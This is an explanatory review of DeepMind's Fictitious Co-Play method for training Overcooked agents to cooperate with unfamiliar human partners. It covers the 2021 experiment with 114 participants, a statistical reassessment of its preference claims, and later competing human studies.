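# The human evaluation of Fictitious Co-Play in Overcooked

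## The game, the training method and the simulated tests

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) is a method for training an AI agent to cooperate with partners it has not played with before, including humans, without using data from human play. Strouse, McKee and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced the method in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They tested it in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, first with simulated partners and then with 114 people.

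The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. In games, the agent usually practises with copies of itself, which researchers call self-play (SP). An agent trained this way often plays very well with its copies and badly with anyone else. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named the missing skill zero-shot coordination. It means working well with a new partner without having practised together.

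### Overcooked and its five kitchens

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked, which the DeepMind team rebuilt with small changes. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. At every step, each cook stands still, moves one cell in one of four directions, or interacts with the cell in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks put three tomatoes into a pot (onions in the 2019 version), wait 20 steps while it cooks, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a delivery station. A cook or a counter can hold only one item at a time. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. During training, the DeepMind agents also received one point for every tomato they put in a pot, to help them start learning.

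The rules are the same everywhere, but each of the five layouts poses its own coordination problem:

- **Cramped** is a single tight room. The cooks mostly have to keep out of each other's way.
- **Asymmetric** has two rooms with one cook in each. The left room has its tomatoes far from the pots and its delivery station close by, and in the right room it is the other way round. Each cook can make soup alone, but the pair does best if each does the job that its room favours.
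- **Ring** is a loop. Both cooks can circulate clockwise or both anticlockwise, and the two choices are equally good. If the cooks choose differently, they block each other.
- **Circuit** is a larger loop around a central counter. A cook can walk the whole way round and work alone, but the pair does better by passing tomatoes across the counter.
- **Forced** puts the tomatoes and dishes in one room and the pots and delivery station in the other. Neither cook can serve anything without the other.

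### Why self-play makes poor partners

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play is safe in such games because all optimal strategies are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one a training run finds. An opponent's mistake only helps the agent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points, the human errs, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent picks the branch that would give both players 8 points if the human followed up correctly, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst outcome on the tree.

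Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two players, A and B, who meet face to face and need to pass each other. They can do so if A goes left and B goes right, or the other way round. Two copies of one agent will settle on one of these solutions by chance, and then have no reason to practise the other. If that agent is paired with a person who uses the other solution, the two collide, and the agent has never learned to give way.

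Treutlein and colleagues illustrate this with robots that swerve to avoid collisions. If each training run settles on left or right at random, robots from different runs crash half the time. Pairing agents from separate runs is called cross-play, and it is an easy way to test whether an agent can work with strangers. The chance of coordinating falls as the number of equally good solutions grows. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and score only if they pull the same one, which happens one time in ten.

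The effect of mismatched partners on scores depends on the layout. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) ran cross-play between self-play agents on the same five layouts. Scores barely changed in Cramped and Asymmetric but fell from 214 points to 96 in Ring.

### The 2019 study: training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues tried to solve this by putting human behaviour into the training. For each layout, they recorded 12 to 17 games in which two people played together. They split the recordings in half and trained a model on each half using behavioural cloning, which teaches a model to predict what a person would do in a given situation. One model became the training partner for a reinforcement learning agent, a method that Strouse and colleagues later named behavioural cloning play (BCP). The other, called the human proxy, stood in for people in simulated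 tests.

The researchers compared the agent trained with a human model to two others. One was trained by self-play and the other by population-based training, in which three agents learn together and an algorithm periodically replaces the worst with an altered copy of the best. These two did very well when paired with agents of their own kind but far worse with the human proxy. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the proxy than they did.

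Carroll and colleagues then hired 60 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent. Agents trained with the human model did best in three layouts and about as well as the better rival in the other two. Overall, their advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01), though the effect was weaker than in simulation. These results exclude 41 games, some because they were broken and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06).

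The agents' behavior in the games fits the left-or-right explanation. In Ring, the self-play agents usually kept to one direction of travel and bumped into the person repeatedly until the person gave way. In Asymmetric, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for a soup from it while its partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the human model used both pots.

Carroll and colleagues also raised an objection to their own interpretation. A model cloned from human play behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes the learner to a wider range of situations. The benefit may have come from that variety, and the model's resemblance to a human may hardly have mattered. They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training was supposed to supply variety and had also failed, but their population had only three members.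 FCP in effect tests this alternative, with far more variety and no human data. Later experiments produced different results on whether adding human data helps further.

### How Fictitious Co-Play works

FCP first builds a pool of practice partners, then trains one agent to play well with all of them.

To build the pool, Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents separately by self-play, for a billion steps each. The agents had the same design and learning algorithm and differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the neural network's starting values. The team saved a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every 10 million steps. They kept three checkpoints per agent, for a total of 96 partners: the untrained agent, the fully trained agent, and the one whose reward came closest to half of the final level.

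In the second stage, a new agent plays one episode after another, each with a partner drawn at random from the pool. Only the new agent learns. Training searches for the best response to the pool, which is the agent π that maximises the average of J(π, p) over the 96 partners. Here J(π, p) is the reward that π can expect with partner p. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent can raise its score only by adapting to them.

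Separate self-play runs can settle on different arbitrary conventions, so a pool with many seeds should contain some partners that circulate clockwise in Ring and some that go the other way. Checkpoints add partners of different skill levels. An untrained partner moves about aimlessly and a half-trained one does part of the job, and a person new to the game may play more like either of them than like an expert. The checkpoints require no extra training, since every run passes through those stages. The word "fictitious" comes from fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which agents train against past versions of their opponents.

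The best response to self-play agents is not always the best way to play with a stranger, as a variant of the lever game shows. Suppose nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two careful strangers should both pull the tenth, because it is the only lever they can agree on without talking. Self-play agents never choose it, and Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained to respond best to a pool of them would pick among the other nine at random. Overcooked is more forgiving because a cook can watch its partner for hundreds of steps. The DeepMind agents had a network with memory, so an FCP agent can in principle see which way its partner is walking and follow.

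### The rival agents

Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with three other training methods. All used the same learning algorithm and network, and differed only in their training partners. The SP agent trained with itself. In population play (PP), 32 agents trained together in random pairs. Unlike the partners in FCP, these agents all learn at the same time and adjust to one another, which pushes them towards playing alike. The BCP agent trained with a behaviourally cloned model of a human, as in 2019.

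The BCP agent relied on little human data. The team recorded five games per layout, each 1,200 steps long, and trained one cloned model on each half of the data. One model became BCP's training partner and the other was kept back as the human proxy, so the partner was trained on the equivalent of two and a half games per layout. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge having less data than the 2019 study, with 12,000 steps per layout against 18,000. But five games of 1,200 steps make 6,000 steps, so their figure must count the two players separately, while the 2019 figure counts each game once. Counted the same way, they had about a third as much data as the 2019 study. They report no noticeable loss in the quality of the clones. Even so, any win over this BCP agent is over a version of the method that used limited human data.

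FCP had its own expense. It needed no human recordings, but it did need 32 complete training runs before the main one could begin.

### The simulated tests

Each agent then played with three kinds of partner it had not trained with. The first was the human proxy. The second was a mixed group of 60 self-play agents, covering five new seeds, four network designs and the same three stages of training. The third was the five untrained agents from that group, tested on their own. Every pair played ten episodes of 540 steps in each layout, and the team counted the deliveries the two players made together. The team tested five training seeds of each method, except for PP, where it tested five agents from a single population.

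FCP beat SP, PP and BCP with all three kinds of partner, on every layout. The result with the human proxy is the strongest evidence for FCP, because BCP had trained with the same kind of model, built from the other half of the same recordings, and FCP had trained with nothing like it. The other two tests favoured FCP because the partners came from a process much like the one that produced its own training pool. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge this for the untrained partners, but found the other methods' poor performance with them more striking.

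The researchers also tested variants of the method to see which kind of variety among partners mattered. One variant, FCP without checkpoints, trained only with the 32 fully trained partners. Two others used partners that differed in network design as well as seed, with or without memory and with wide or narrow networks. The table shows average deliveries per episode.

| Test partner | FCP | FCP without checkpoints | FCP with varied networks | Varied networks, no checkpoints |
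|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Mixed self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without checkpoints, deliveries with the human proxy fell by more than half, and those with untrained partners fell almost to zero. Varying the networks recovered some of the loss but did not increase deliveries when checkpoints were already included. FCP delivered 8.6 soups with an untrained partner, only two fewer than with the human proxy, even though an untrained partner contributes very little on purpose. Part of FCP's strength is therefore probably its ability to get the work done despite an unhelpful partner, which is a useful skill but a more modest one than coordinating.

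The number of partners mattered less. With the human proxy, FCP made 8.4 deliveries when the pool came from 4 self-play agents, 9.1 with 8, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32. The gains then levelled off, with 10.4 deliveries at 64 and 10.8 at 128, differences no larger than the spread between training seeds. Training with even the smallest pool, 4 agents with three checkpoints each, led to far more deliveries than training with 32 fully trained agents without checkpoints (8.4 against 4.7). In this game, differences in skill among the partners mattered more than a large number of conventions. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, still list as an open problem how to build a pool that covers the partners an agent will actually meet.

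Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Strouse and colleagues used the simulated scores as a substitute to guide their choice of agents for the human experiment. That experiment compared FCP with SP, PP, BCP and FCP without checkpoints. People also delivered fewer dishes with the version without checkpoints than with full FCP.

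## The experiment with 114 human partners

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants for online studies. All lived in the United States, had completed at least 20 earlier studies, and had an approval rate of at least 95%. About 60% were men and 38% women, and the median age was between 25 and 34.

Participants read the instructions and practised making a soup alone, then played 20 episodes with an agent as the second cook. Each episode lasted 300 steps, or one minute, and a session took 31 minutes on average. Participants were paid $4.00 plus 10 cents for every dish served. The average bonus was $6.74, which corresponds to about 67 dishes per person, or between three and four per episode across all agents and kitchens.

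Each person played four episodes on each of the five layouts, which came in random order. Their partner in each of a layout's four episodes was a different kind of agent, chosen at random from five kinds (FCP, FCP without checkpoints, SP, PP and BCP). After every second episode, participants compared their last two partners on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one, through no preference, to a strong preference for the other. At the end, they could comment on their partners in their own words.

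In the 2019 experiment, Carroll and colleagues gave each of their 60 participants only one kind of agent. Each kind had about 20 players, so a few very good or very clumsy ones could shift its average, and no participant could compare two agents. The DeepMind team wanted to measure preferences as well as scores, so they had everyone play with every kind. This also made the score comparison fairer, since a person who is slow with the keyboard is slow with all five agents. However, people get better over 20 episodes and may carry habits from one partner to the next. The random order spreads these effects across the agents.

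### Scores

People delivered more soups with FCP agents than with any other agents. Strouse and colleagues report the comparisons as t-values, the gap between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that gap, so a larger value means a clearer difference. The t-values for FCP's lead were 7.8 over BCP, 8.2 over PP and 12.3 over SP. In a separate analysis, the t-value for its lead over FCP without checkpoints was 14.4. All four have p < 0.001, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. BCP also beat SP (t = 4.5, p < 0.001), but BCP and PP did not differ significantly.

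The t-values also indicate roughly how far apart the agents were. Each kind of agent played about the same number of episodes, so the values from the main analysis share nearly the same unit and can be subtracted. Subtracting 7.8 from 12.3 gives 4.5, exactly the reported lead of BCP over SP. The same method puts PP about 4.1 ahead of SP, and BCP only about 0.4 ahead of PP. Training with a model of human play therefore closed a little more than a third of the gap between SP and FCP, and population play closed about a third. The 14.4 comes from a different analysis with its own unit, so it can't be placed precisely on this scale, but it suggests that people scored about as poorly with the version without checkpoints as with the self-play agent.

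FCP did as well as or better than every rival on each of the five layouts. Unlike part of the 2019 result, this one doesn't depend on leaving out inconvenient games. The degrees of freedom, which reflect how many observations a test uses, fit 456 episodes for each of the five kinds of agent, or all 2,280 episodes that the 114 people played. The DeepMind analysis adjusted for differences between people but apparently not for differences between layouts. Some layouts yield more soup whoever is cooking, and this variation counts as noise, which should have made FCP's lead harder to detect.

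BCP and PP tied, whereas in 2019 the agent trained with a human model clearly beat the one trained in a population. Strouse and colleagues think the earlier population of three agents may have been too small to keep any variety. They also used a different learning algorithm and trained one agent to play all five layouts, whereas Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each. BCP also learned from much less human data this time, which may have made it weaker.

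### Preferences

Participants preferred FCP to each of the other agents, but by very different margins. The table sets these preferences beside the differences in score.

| FCP compared with | Lead in deliveries (t) | Preference for FCP (t) | p-value of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 12.3 | 4.9 | < 0.001 |
| FCP without checkpoints | 14.4 | 3.0 | 0.003 |
| PP | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0.011 |
| BCP | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.047 |

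The t-values for preferences are smaller partly because there were fewer observations. Each person gave a preference only once every two episodes, and those answers were spread over ten pairs of agents.

Participants earned money for each dish, so they had a reason to like whichever partner helped them serve more. However, they preferred BCP to PP (t = 3.1, p = 0.003) even though they delivered about as many soups with either. The BCP agent was trained with a model of a person, which may have made it easier to work with, but the experiment did not test this.

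A later experiment, reported in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, 2022), also found that people judge an agent by more than its score. Participants played Coins, a two-player game in which the players' interests partly conflict. An agent's perceived warmth and competence helped predict which agents people said they preferred, even after accounting for scores. After an episode, participants also chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone, and their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than the scores did. The Overcooked participants stated their preferences but did not get to choose a partner.

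The preference for FCP also varied by kitchen. On Asymmetric and Forced, where each cook has a separate room, participants sometimes preferred other agents. Part of FCP's appeal may therefore have been that it stayed out of people's way, which is no advantage when the cooks are already separated.

### How strong was the preference over BCP?

In their abstract, Strouse and colleagues write that people reported a "strong subjective preference" for FCP over all rivals. The comparison with BCP matters most because BCP was the only rival trained with human data, but this comparison also has the weakest evidence. The calculations below are not in the paper.

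Each of the 114 participants made ten comparisons between two partners, for a total of 1,140. Five kinds of agent can form ten pairs, so if the random draw produced each pair equally often, about 114 comparisons were between FCP and BCP, or about one per participant. Participants based each of these comparisons on one minute of play with each agent.

Running several tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. A threshold of p < 0.05 accepts a 5% risk on each test, so the chance of at least one false alarm across four independent tests is about 19%. The researchers adjusted for this in the scores with the Tukey method, a standard correction, but they report no such correction for the preferences.

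The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with four tests each p-value must be below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. The preferences for FCP over SP, FCP without checkpoints and PP remain significant, though the one over PP only narrowly. The preference over BCP (p = 0.047) is no longer significant.

Holm's method limits the overall risk of a false alarm to the same 5% but is less strict. As *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* explains, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and loosens the threshold at each step. It stops at the first p-value that fails. Here the steps are:

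1. SP: below 0.001, against a threshold of 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125.
2. FCP without checkpoints: 0.003, against 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.0167.
3. PP: 0.011, against 0.05 / 2 = 0.025.
4. BCP: 0.047, against 0.05.

All four comparisons pass under Holm's method. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and detects more real effects, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's stricter result. But the preference over BCP would have failed if the researchers had included one more comparison with a p-value above 0.047, because its threshold would then have been 0.025.

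A p-value cannot show that a preference is strong, whichever correction is used. Stang and Rothman (2024), in *Authors’ Reply*, quote the American Statistical Association's statement that statistical significance "does not measure the size of an effect". They also quote an editorial that argues against treating 0.049 and 0.051 as different in kind, which is a good reason not to put too much weight on which side of a significance threshold 0.047 falls.

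*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, recommends judging the size of an effect by its confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. With p = 0.047, the 95% interval for the preference over BCP runs from just above zero, a preference too small for anyone to notice, to almost twice the observed average.

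Dividing each t-value by the square root of 114 gives a rough estimate of the size of each preference in standard deviations of the answers. The preference for FCP is about 0.19 standard deviations over BCP, 0.23 over PP, 0.28 over FCP without checkpoints and 0.46 over SP. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 57 people in 100 would lean towards FCP over BCP, and about 68 in 100 would lean towards FCP over SP. These figures are approximate, but they make "strong" hard to defend as a description of the preference over BCP. In the body of the paper, Strouse and colleagues accurately call that preference "significant".

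The evidence on scores is much firmer, because FCP's lead over BCP in deliveries would remain significant after any reasonable correction. People served clearly more soup with FCP than with BCP, the agent trained on human data, and liked FCP slightly more.

### How the cooks behaved

Strouse and colleagues then looked through the recorded games for explanations. They call this analysis exploratory and give no significance tests for it.

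The researchers first measured how often each player moved, reasoning that a player who keeps moving is probably not stuck behind a partner. FCP moved in 35% of steps and moved more often than the other agents on every layout except Forced. People moved rarely. SP and PP agents hardly ever meet partners who often stand still in training, whereas BCP had met them through its model of human play and FCP through its varied pool of training partners.

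Fewer collisions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because FCP also moved most on Asymmetric, where the cooks never collide. It may have done more of the work there, or waited less at the pots. Some of the movement could also have been pointless wandering, which this measure cannot separate from useful trips.

The second measure, for layouts with two cooking pots, was how unevenly each player used them, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one pot. People scored 0.14 and FCP 0.11, which means that FCP used one pot 55.5% of the time and the other 44.5%. All the other agents strongly favoured a single pot, as did the self-play agent that Carroll and colleagues tested.

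Using both pots makes an agent easier to work with, but it does not prove that the agent responds to its partner. An agent that alternated between the pots regardless of what its partner did would also score close to 0. Testing for adaptation would require checking whether FCP changed pots when its partner did.

One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know how to move around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". To the same participant, work seemed most efficient when a partner picked one job, such as filling the pot, and left the other job to the human. Another participant liked partners who would accept tomatoes and plates from them, "since I maneuvered slower than them", and found it hard "when they did not work on the same goal together".

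These comments fit the idea that good partners make room and share the work. But participants wrote them at the end of the session, about all their partners together, so they can't be matched to particular agents. The partner that got stuck could have been any of the agents, including FCP. The researchers also published only a sample of the comments.

### Limits of the design

The experiment had no teams of two people, so the 2021 results rank the agents against one another but don't show whether a participant would have done better with another person. Carroll and colleagues had included human pairs, and on some layouts their agent trained with a human model did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

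The short episodes were suited to testing how well an agent works with a stranger, but they are less informative about longer partnerships. Carroll and colleagues suspected that people learn an agent's habits and work around them, and that this helps self-play agents the most because their habits are rigid. In the DeepMind experiment, the partner changed every minute, so participants had little time to learn anyone's habits. If a person played with the same self-play agent for an hour, they might learn which pot it uses and when to step aside, and FCP's lead could shrink.

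Participants saw the whole kitchen from a fixed point above, while the agents saw a window of seven by seven cells that moved with them. The agents trained better and handled new situations better with the moving view, which is why they used it, but people found it disorienting. The agents could also act five times a second without tiring, which few people can match on a keyboard. Some of FCP's advantage may therefore come from coping with a slow partner, which would fit its good results with untrained partners in simulation.

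Another limitation is that the statistical analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between training runs of the same method, so the p-values apply only to the particular agents people played with. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination (2026)* describes a later study with 73 participants in which the researchers picked each agent at random from eight training runs to reduce this problem.

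Strouse and colleagues tested one game, which they chose so they could compare their results with earlier work. The agents had never played with the participants, but they had all practised in the five kitchens used in the experiment.

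## What other experiments with human partners found

Since 2021, several groups have had people play Overcooked with an FCP agent to compare it with their own new method. The new method usually won, often by a wide margin. Each group trained its own version of FCP rather than using DeepMind's agent, with a different learning algorithm and, where the papers give the figure, a pool of 24 to 36 partners instead of 96. The groups also had more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. A low FCP score in these studies is therefore evidence about one group's version, and should not count as a failed replication of the 2021 result.

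### Partners who want something else

The partners in FCP's pool follow different conventions and differ in skill, but they all learned from the same reward, the game's score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that people often have other aims, even when they know how the game awards points.

Their example is a kitchen called Distant Tomato, which accepts soup made from three onions or three tomatoes. Mixed soup scores nothing. Tomato soup takes much more walking, so onion soup scores highest, and every self-play agent in FCP's pool learned to make only that. Earlier checkpoints were less skilled but had the same goal, so the FCP agent never practised with a partner who insisted on tomatoes. When it met one, it added onions to the tomatoes in the pot and spoiled the soup. DeepMind's kitchens had only one ingredient,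 so they could not expose this weakness.

Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), adds partners with unusual aims to the pool:

1. The researchers draw a hidden reward at random. It has the form R = w · φ, where φ records game events, such as picking up a tomato or putting an onion in a pot, and w gives each event a positive, negative or zero value.
2. Two agents train together. One maximises the hidden reward and the other maximises the game's normal score.
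3. After 36 such runs, the researchers keep the 18 partners whose behaviour differs most and add 18 partners trained on the normal score.
4. A new agent trains with this pool to maximise the normal score.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is the best response to some hidden reward, so in principle the method could produce any partner who does not adapt. But they choose the events by hand for each kitchen, so the pool can only contain partners whose preferences can be defined by those events.

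The researchers tested HSP, FCP and two other methods with 60 volunteers, 12 in each of five kitchens. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with all four agents and ranked them by how helpful they were. They then played 24 games with instructions to score as high as possible. The researchers slowed the agents down to roughly human speed because people in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable with fast agents and could contribute little. The table shows average points per game in the scoring stage, averaged over the two starting positions.

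| Kitchen | FCP | HSP |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 330 | 327 |
| Ring | 183 | 187 |
| Circuit | 123 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 383 |

In Distant Tomato, the FCP agent never added a tomato to a pot that already held tomatoes, while the HSP agent did so 1.41 times on average. Yet FCP scored about the same as HSP when people chose onions (343.65 and 340.3 points), and slightly more over all games, though the difference is small compared with the variation between games. Helping a person make tomato soup may lower the score, since tomato soup is slower to make. People can also stop adding tomatoes when a partner keeps adding onions. With a scripted partner that only ever adds tomatoes, FCP scored 15.6 points and HSP scored 277.9.

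HSP's clearest gains with people came in two other kitchens. Many Orders has three pots, and the FCP agent made little use of the middle one, taking 1.93 soups from it per game compared with 5.64 for HSP. In Circuit, HSP passed onions across the central counter more often. Using every pot and passing onions are good play, so the partners with hidden rewards probably helped by adding variety to the pool, whether or not they resembled people.

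The volunteers ranked HSP above FCP in all five kitchens, though each kitchen had only 12 people, so one person's ranking can move the result by 8 to 17 percentage points.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, also criticise methods like FCP, but for maximising an agent's average reward over a pool of partners. That average can rise while the agent remains unable to work with some of them. Their method, COLE, repeatedly estimates which partners are hardest to cooperate with and gives them more weight in training. Each of 130 participants compared COLE with one other agent, assigned at random, on fluency, mutual understanding and personal preference, and participants generally preferred COLE. Li and colleagues base their claim of higher scores on tests with other agents and a human proxy, so their evidence from people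 is mainly about how the agents felt to play with.

### Does human data help after all?

In the 2021 experiment, people scored higher with FCP than with BCP, the agent trained with a model of human play. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. They recruited 80 people through Prolific and tested nine agents in one-minute games in two kitchens, Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second has the same shape as Circuit but offers both onions and tomatoes, so a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup.

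The paper's own method, GAMMA, uses a generative model to create training partners. The model compresses a recording of a player into 16 numbers and learns to reproduce the player's actions from them. Drawing new numbers produces new partners, including some whose style lies between those in the recordings. The recordings can come from people or from an existing pool of agents. One version, labelled human-adaptive GAMMA in the table, learns from a pool of agents and then uses a small amount of human data to make human-like partners more likely to be drawn.

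The table also includes two methods related to FCP that use no human data. MEP rewards the agents in the pool for behaving differently from one another. CoMeDi trains partners that play well with themselves but badly with each other, and includes a safeguard against deliberate sabotage.

| Agent | Trained with human data | Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | no | 26.2 | 34.4 |
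| CoMeDi | no | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| MEP | no | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| BCP | yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| FCP with GAMMA | no | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| MEP with GAMMA | no | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA | yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

People scored twice as much with BCP as with FCP in Circuit and two and a half times as much in Multi-strategy Counter, where BCP was the best of the existing methods. Liang and colleagues did not test the difference between BCP and FCP directly; their Holm-corrected tests compare each GAMMA agent with its rivals. Human-adaptive GAMMA beat FCP in both kitchens and BCP in Circuit, but its lead over BCP in Multi-strategy Counter was not significant (p = 0.426). In the paper's text, human-adaptive GAMMA's lead over the strongest existing methods is given as 60% in Circuit and 43% in Multi-strategy Counter, but the leads calculated from the scores in the paper's table are about 20% and 9%.

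Some of the p-values are also implausibly small. The p-value comparing human-adaptive GAMMA with FCP in Circuit is about 10⁻¹¹³, far smaller than the reported averages and errors could produce if each of the 80 people counted once per agent. The test probably treated many measurements from the same person as independent, which exaggerates certainty. A rough check still suggests that BCP's lead over FCP is real. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, scores in Circuit varied by about 28 points from game to game. If scores varied that much here and each agent played only 40 games, BCP's 27-point lead in Circuit would be more than four times its standard error.

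The new kitchen is harder, and BCP's lead was larger there, so difficulty may partly explain why the ranking changed. It cannot be the whole explanation, because BCP also won in Circuit, which DeepMind had used.

BCP may also have had more training data. For Circuit, Liang and colleagues used the 2019 study's recordings of 15 games of about 1,200 steps each, while DeepMind had recorded five games of that length. The amount for Multi-strategy Counter is unclear. One appendix reports 38 games of about 400 steps, but another says only 11 were available for training. Eleven games make about 4,400 steps, not much more than the 3,000 DeepMind used to train its model of a human partner. If only 11 games were available, extra data explains little of BCP's success in the new kitchen.

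The most likely reason is that this version of FCP was weak. Liang and colleagues built its pool from 8 self-play agents with three checkpoints each, while DeepMind used 32 agents. In DeepMind's simulations, cutting the pool to 8 agents reduced deliveries with the human proxy by only about 14%, so pool size alone would not halve the score. Shorter training may also have contributed. Liang and colleagues trained agents on simulated partners for 100 million steps and agents on human data for 150 million, while each self-play agent in DeepMind's pool trained for a billion.

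A comparison with MEP suggests the same. When Yu and colleagues tested both methods with people in Circuit, FCP's score was 91% of MEP's. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, which built on Yu and colleagues' code, it was only 34%. The behaviour in the FCP pool was still useful. Using the same pool for GAMMA more than doubled the score in Circuit and nearly doubled it in the other kitchen.

The evidence on whether human data helps is more mixed than the comparison between FCP and BCP. MEP, which uses no human data, beat BCP by 23 points in Circuit but lost to it by 21 in Multi-strategy Counter. Human-adaptive GAMMA, which uses both MEP's pool and human recordings, outscored GAMMA with MEP's pool alone by 10 points in Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter. Human data seems to have helped somewhat, but the choice of method mattered more.

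Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, retested FCP and BCP in the same two kitchens with 40 people from Prolific. Their method, GOAT, combines a GAMMA-style model of partners with an adversary that searches for the partners an agent most needs to practise with. The adversary maximises J(p, p) − J(p, c), the score that partner p gets with a copy of itself minus its score with c, the agent in training. A partner that refuses to help also scores badly with its own copy, so this difference stays small. An adversary that only minimised the agent's score would settle on such partners. In one such case, the partner stood still in a corner.

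People scored significantly more with GOAT than with FCP or BCP in both kitchens. In Circuit, GOAT did about as well as MEP and GAMMA. In Multi-strategy Counter, people scored 38% more with GOAT than with GAMMA, the previous best method. Chaudhary and colleagues show the average scores only in bar charts and do not test FCP against BCP. Their p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁸⁰ with 40 participants, have the same problem as those in the GAMMA study. The two studies also share authors and code, so they are not fully independent evidence on FCP. But GOAT was trained without human data, and its lead over BCP supports the 2021 paper's broader claim that an agent can learn to work with people without such data.

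### The 2026 studies

FCP ranked near the bottom in an experiment that Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. They had 40 people play one-minute games on all five standard layouts with seven kinds of agent, without telling them which was which. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), penalises training partners for approaching certain situations in the game. For instance, a partner that loses points for using its usual route must find another way to do its job. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself.

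Kang and colleagues counted an average of 1.4 deliveries per game with FCP across the five layouts, compared with 1.2 with a self-play agent, 2.1 with MEP and 2.9 with SBC. GAMMA also averaged 1.4, although it had done far better than FCP in Liang and colleagues' experiment, so the rankings of these methods evidently depend a good deal on who trains the agents.

FCP's small lead over self-play with people is surprising because the same agents differed greatly in cross-play. FCP agents scored 166 points in Ring and 107 in Circuit, while self-play agents scored 41 and 32. The make-up of the training pool may explain the smaller lead with people. Kang and colleagues built the pool from ten self-play agents, with checkpoints saved after 10, 20 and 30 million steps of a 30-million-step run, so it contained no untrained partners. DeepMind had found that FCP without checkpoints did about as poorly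 with people as self-play. A pool without beginners may prepare an agent for the habits of other trained agents but not for slow or confused humans.

FCP also lost in the experiment with 73 people in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, which used the Ring and Circuit kitchens. The winning method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), extends FCP. It uses the same kind of partner pool but trains the partners and the final agent in many computer-generated kitchens. The agent also learns to predict what happens next in the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do. CECP scored significantly more than FCP and every other rival, even though FCP had trained in the two test kitchens and CECP had not. This suggests that FCP's way of creating partners still works well when the agent also has to cope with unfamiliar kitchens.

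Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, also ran a study with 30 human participants. They left out FCP because they included only the three methods that had done best in earlier tests, where language models played the part of human partners with different personalities. FCP averaged 110.6 points in those tests, against 133.7 for MEP, 158.6 for GAMMA and 186.9 for Sheng and Paleja's own method. These scores are weak evidence of how people would have fared with FCP.

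### Did people like the agents that scored well?

Participants mostly gave better ratings to the agents that scored higher. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, SBC had the highest scores, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. Participants in the CECP study rated the winning agent as the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, ratings generally followed scores, and FCP drew some harsh comments, including one participant's that it "got in the way and didn't help at all". But BCP drew similar complaints despite scoring much higher.

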